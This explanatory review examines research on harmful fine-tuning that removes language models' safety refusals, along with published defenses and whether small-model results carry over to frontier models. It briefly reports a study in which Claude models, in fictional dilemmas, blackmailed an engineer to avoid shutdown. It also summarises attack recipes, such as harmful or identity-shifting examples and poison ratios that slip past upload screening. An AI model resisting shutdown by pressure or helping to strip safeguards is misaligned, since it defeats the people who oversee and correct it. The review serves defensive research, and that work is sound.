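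The most thorough test for large open-weight models comes from a developer, OpenAI. Before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained a near-final version further with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. With mild tuning of the settings, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

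OpenAI had put far more into these refusals than an in-house alignment stage does, using its latest safety data and methods, which teach a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. However, the study's hypothetical attacker had strong technical skills, infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The study shows that removal is possible at this scale, but it doesn't report how little training would have been enough.

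Harmful fine-tuning has also broken the refusals of intermediate-size models. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data affected a 14B Qwen model much as it did smaller models, and Hossain and colleagues had similar results at 32B and 70B.

Some leading open-weight models will attempt harmful tasks without any fine-tuning. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations during the tests. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports almost no guardrails on open-weight models after other people had edited their weights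 to remove refusals. Neither result is about fine-tuning, but both matter when planning a fine-tuning experiment because a model that already complies has little safety behavior to lose.

### How much damage an attack does

The amount of damage is much harder to generalize from one model to another. The table shows the percentage of answers that got the worst harm rating before and after fine-tuning in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

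| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 0.3 → 50.0 | 1.8 → 88.8 |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 0.3 → 80.0 | 1.8 → 91.8 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 3 epochs | 0 → 54.2 | 0 → 7.3 |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0 → 68.2 | 0 → 87.3 |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 0.3 → 16.1 | 5.5 → 31.8 |

Three epochs of identity shifting barely affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Llama gave the most harmful kind of answer more than half the time. After ten epochs, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more harmful than Llama. Someone who stopped at three epochs would have concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more robust. The cause of this difference is hard to identify, because OpenAI let customers set the number of epochs but not the learning rate or anything else.

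The attack recipe also matters a great deal on a single model. Learning rate times steps, a rough measure of how much training an attack does, was 0.00025 for the ten-example attack on Llama, one eightieth of the 0.02 in *Booster*. The Llama attack still pushed half of the answers to the top of the harm scale. Unlike the *Booster* attack, it trained all the weights and used only harmful examples.

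Frontier models differ from in-house aligned models in several other ways that could affect the damage from harmful fine-tuning. For example, frontier developers use much more safety data. On small models, larger safety datasets gave inconsistent protection. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model with stronger initial safety may keep more of its refusals after an attack, but this evidence also comes from small instruct models.

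Developers' safety data is also more varied, and Anthropic has published some evidence on the effect of variety. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. They first trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the misbehavior rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

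Training on 85 million tokens of cases like the test improved results on that test but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. A 3-million-token dataset in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas gave the same improvement on the test, and the model trained on it also did better on the audits.

This result concerns generalization. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning on a customer's data could undo the training, but the result is another reason to test an in-house aligned model on prompts from outside BeaverTails.

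They did find that the improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier stages, whereas a customer's fine-tuning isn't meant to make the model harmless. Extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks would be a closer comparison, but Anthropic acknowledges in a separate project, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, that it didn't test whether alignment gains last through such training.

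Reasoning models have a reasoning mode that Llama-2-7B doesn't. *Fool's Gold* (2026) points out that reports of tampering tests rarely state whether this mode was on, although it measurably changes the outcome. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, and it still stopped refusing. A weaker attack might leave a model that refuses when it reasons first and complies when it doesn't, so a single harmful score could reflect either behavior.

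The harmful score, the percentage of answers flagged as harmful, also doesn't measure what the model can do. After the attack, gpt-oss complied with nearly every unsafe prompt, which would count as almost total damage in a BeaverTails experiment. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even versions fine-tuned for biology or hacking stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat the company's o3 model by one point, and it did worse on the rest. That comparison is already dated, since OpenAI is retiring o3 on December 11, 2026. The same loss of refusals would matter more in a stronger model, even if the harmful score were the same.

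Some developers try to limit the knowledge itself by filtering the pretraining data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a similarly capable model that had kept the full biology datasets. They trained both models to stop refusing, and the gap between the models' biology scores was about the same as the gap between their general scores. Halving a few datasets therefore seems to have had little effect, though a stricter filter might do more. In July 2026, Anthropic described another approach, which isolates dual-use knowledge in modules that a developer can switch off. If this works, a model fine-tuned to answer harmful requests could still lack much of the knowledge it needs. In-house experiments on Llama-2-7B can't study such measures, because the experiments start after pretraining.

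A provider can also screen what customers upload, although *Jailbreak-Tuning* found in 2025 that not every large provider did. The harmful pairs in a BeaverTails attack would be easy to detect. When Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate their 100 harmful examples, it gave all of them the maximum score. If a filter caught 95 of the 100 harmful examples in a standard upload of 1,000, the poison ratio would fall from 10% to 5/905, or about 0.6%, which is below the 5% that is the lowest nonzero ratio in *Booster*'s main results.

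Screening doesn't prevent ordinary data from accidentally weakening refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 84 of 138 fine-tunes on harmless datasets raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points. One of the models had 30 billion parameters. The other 54 fine-tunes did less damage or none, so the size of the effect varies even among released models. A provider can at least test the finished model and decline to serve it, a step the standard experiment leaves out.

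### Who can still fine-tune a commercial model

The usual experiment imitates a service that lets any customer upload data, and OpenAI is closing its version. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model, which for GPT-4.1 happens on January 14, 2027.

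Even before OpenAI began winding down its fine-tuning API, customers couldn't fine-tune its newest models. According to one developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the only options were GPT-4.1 variants for supervised fine-tuning and o4-mini for reinforcement learning.

Google is still expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from November 20, 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a current commercial model, though the same notes cover the newer Gemini 4 Neon. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes open fine-tuning interfaces as an inherent risk for both commercial and open models. No provider can withdraw access to fine-tuning when the weights are open.

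These limits reduce the number of possible attackers but don't make any model harder to damage. They also mean that a defense for fine-tuning services now has to protect models like Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Which defense is best

No published defense against harmful fine-tuning appears to have been tested on a current frontier model. In the closest test, which is three years old, Qi and colleagues mixed safe examples into the data they uploaded for GPT-3.5 Turbo, much as SafeInstr does. With 100 harmful examples and no safe ones, 91.8% of the answers got the worst rating. Adding 10 safe examples lowered this to 72.1%, adding 50 to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%.

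Hsiung and colleagues saw a similar benefit on Llama-2-7B, so the direction of the effect held on a commercial model. But even the best result left GPT-3.5 Turbo far above its original 1.8%. With Alpaca as the user's data, 1,000 safe examples did no better than 500. Neither experiment compared safe-data mixing with other defenses on the commercial model, so we can't tell from them how the defenses would rank there.

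Wallace and colleagues write that safe open releases will probably require new methods, including ways to stop users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, and they cite TAR, Booster and Lisa as examples. They had a large model and a strong attack with which to test these defenses, but they did not apply any of them to gpt-oss.

Small-model rankings aren't a good substitute, because they can change between a base model and its chat version. SimPO was the clearest case, but its 46-point advantage on the chat model may come from comparing two different experiments. Chen and colleagues list exactly the same rates for the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat as Qi and colleagues, and probably took them from the earlier paper.

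Papers also tend to report better results for their own defenses than other researchers can reproduce. A review by Casper and others, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that defense papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, but that the most any defense withstood under independent attack was several hundred. A frontier developer deciding whether to adopt a defense has reason to discount the published numbers heavily.

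Loss of capability is another obstacle. Hossain and colleagues tested a hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers had published. TAR lowered the worst-case harm score by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from failures to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Tuning a defense's settings can reduce the loss, as it did for Booster on the same starting model, from 14 points to 8. Even an 8-point loss would be large for a company that competes on capability.

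It's also unclear where an alignment-stage defense would go in a developer's training. Vaccine and Booster change the loss of a single SFT stage, and the attack comes right after it. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe training on synthetic documents, then SFT, then reinforcement learning in many environments. If the defense came early, the later stages might weaken it, or it might make those stages less effective. Putting it last, as TAR does, avoids both problems but means altering a finished model that the developer has already tested.

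### The arguments for and against transfer

One argument for small-model research is that several effects have already carried over to larger models. Harmful examples undo refusals in a 7B model and in gpt-oss-120b. Harmless instruction data weakened the safety training of Llama-2-7B-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and including safe examples in the user's data helped on small and commercial models. These models all learn by gradient descent on predicted tokens, and their safety training is a late and comparatively small adjustment to what they learned in pretraining. It would be surprising if that adjustment were fragile at 7 billion parameters but secure at some larger size.

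Frontier developers also rely on low-compute experiments. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their work with SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Anthropic then applied these techniques to its production models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. This supports using a simpler training method to choose what to try at full scale. It supports using a simpler model less strongly, because the experiments ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models, which Anthropic had pretrained itself.

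The opposing argument is that an in-house model differs from a frontier model in nearly everything that determines how much damage harmful fine-tuning does. It starts from a different level of safety, an attack may have to teach it to answer questions as well as to comply with harmful requests, and nobody screens the fine-tuning data or tests the fine-tuned model before release. If the ranking of two defenses can depend on whether researchers start from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-7B-chat, there is little reason to expect it to hold when the developer, training method and scale all change.

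The standard test may also measure the wrong kind of failure. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude 4 misbehaved in agentic dilemmas largely because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. Such training had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. A customer's fine-tuning might leave a frontier model's refusals in chat intact but make it less safe as an agent, and 500 single questions from BeaverTails would not detect this.

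The argument that results from small models hold for frontier models is convincing about which effects exist and their direction. The argument against is stronger for the size of the damage and the ranking of defenses, because even the differences among small models are large and poorly understood. A ranking from in-house models is a reasonable way to choose two or three defenses for a more expensive test, but not to choose one for deployment.

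### Who could run the missing test

Only a developer can fully test an alignment-stage defense, because it has the safety data, training code and intermediate checkpoints needed to produce two versions of a model that differ only in the defense. It could fine-tune both versions with clean data and with several amounts of harmful data, first with its screening off, to measure the model itself, and then with screening on, to measure what a customer could achieve. The test would have to include agentic tasks and general ability, with reasoning on and off. The attacks would cost little compared with training the model.

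Outside evaluators could do part of this. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its own tests on OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss. When the British and American institutes evaluated Kimi K3, they compared it with closed American models whose system-level safeguards were off, a level of access that ordinary customers don't get. An evaluator who could also fine-tune such a model inside the developer's systems could measure how much damage a given attack does and test defenses that act during or after fine-tuning. The evaluator would still need the developer's help to rebuild the alignment stage.

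Academic groups can study models larger than 8 billion parameters without inside access. The weights of gpt-oss-120b are public, and OpenAI has shown that its refusals can be removed without much loss of ability. A group with enough GPUs could add a defense such as TAR to one copy of the model, leave another undefended, and fine-tune both on increasing amounts of harmful data. This would test a published defense on a model with a frontier developer's safety training, though it would not establish whether the result holds for current frontier models.
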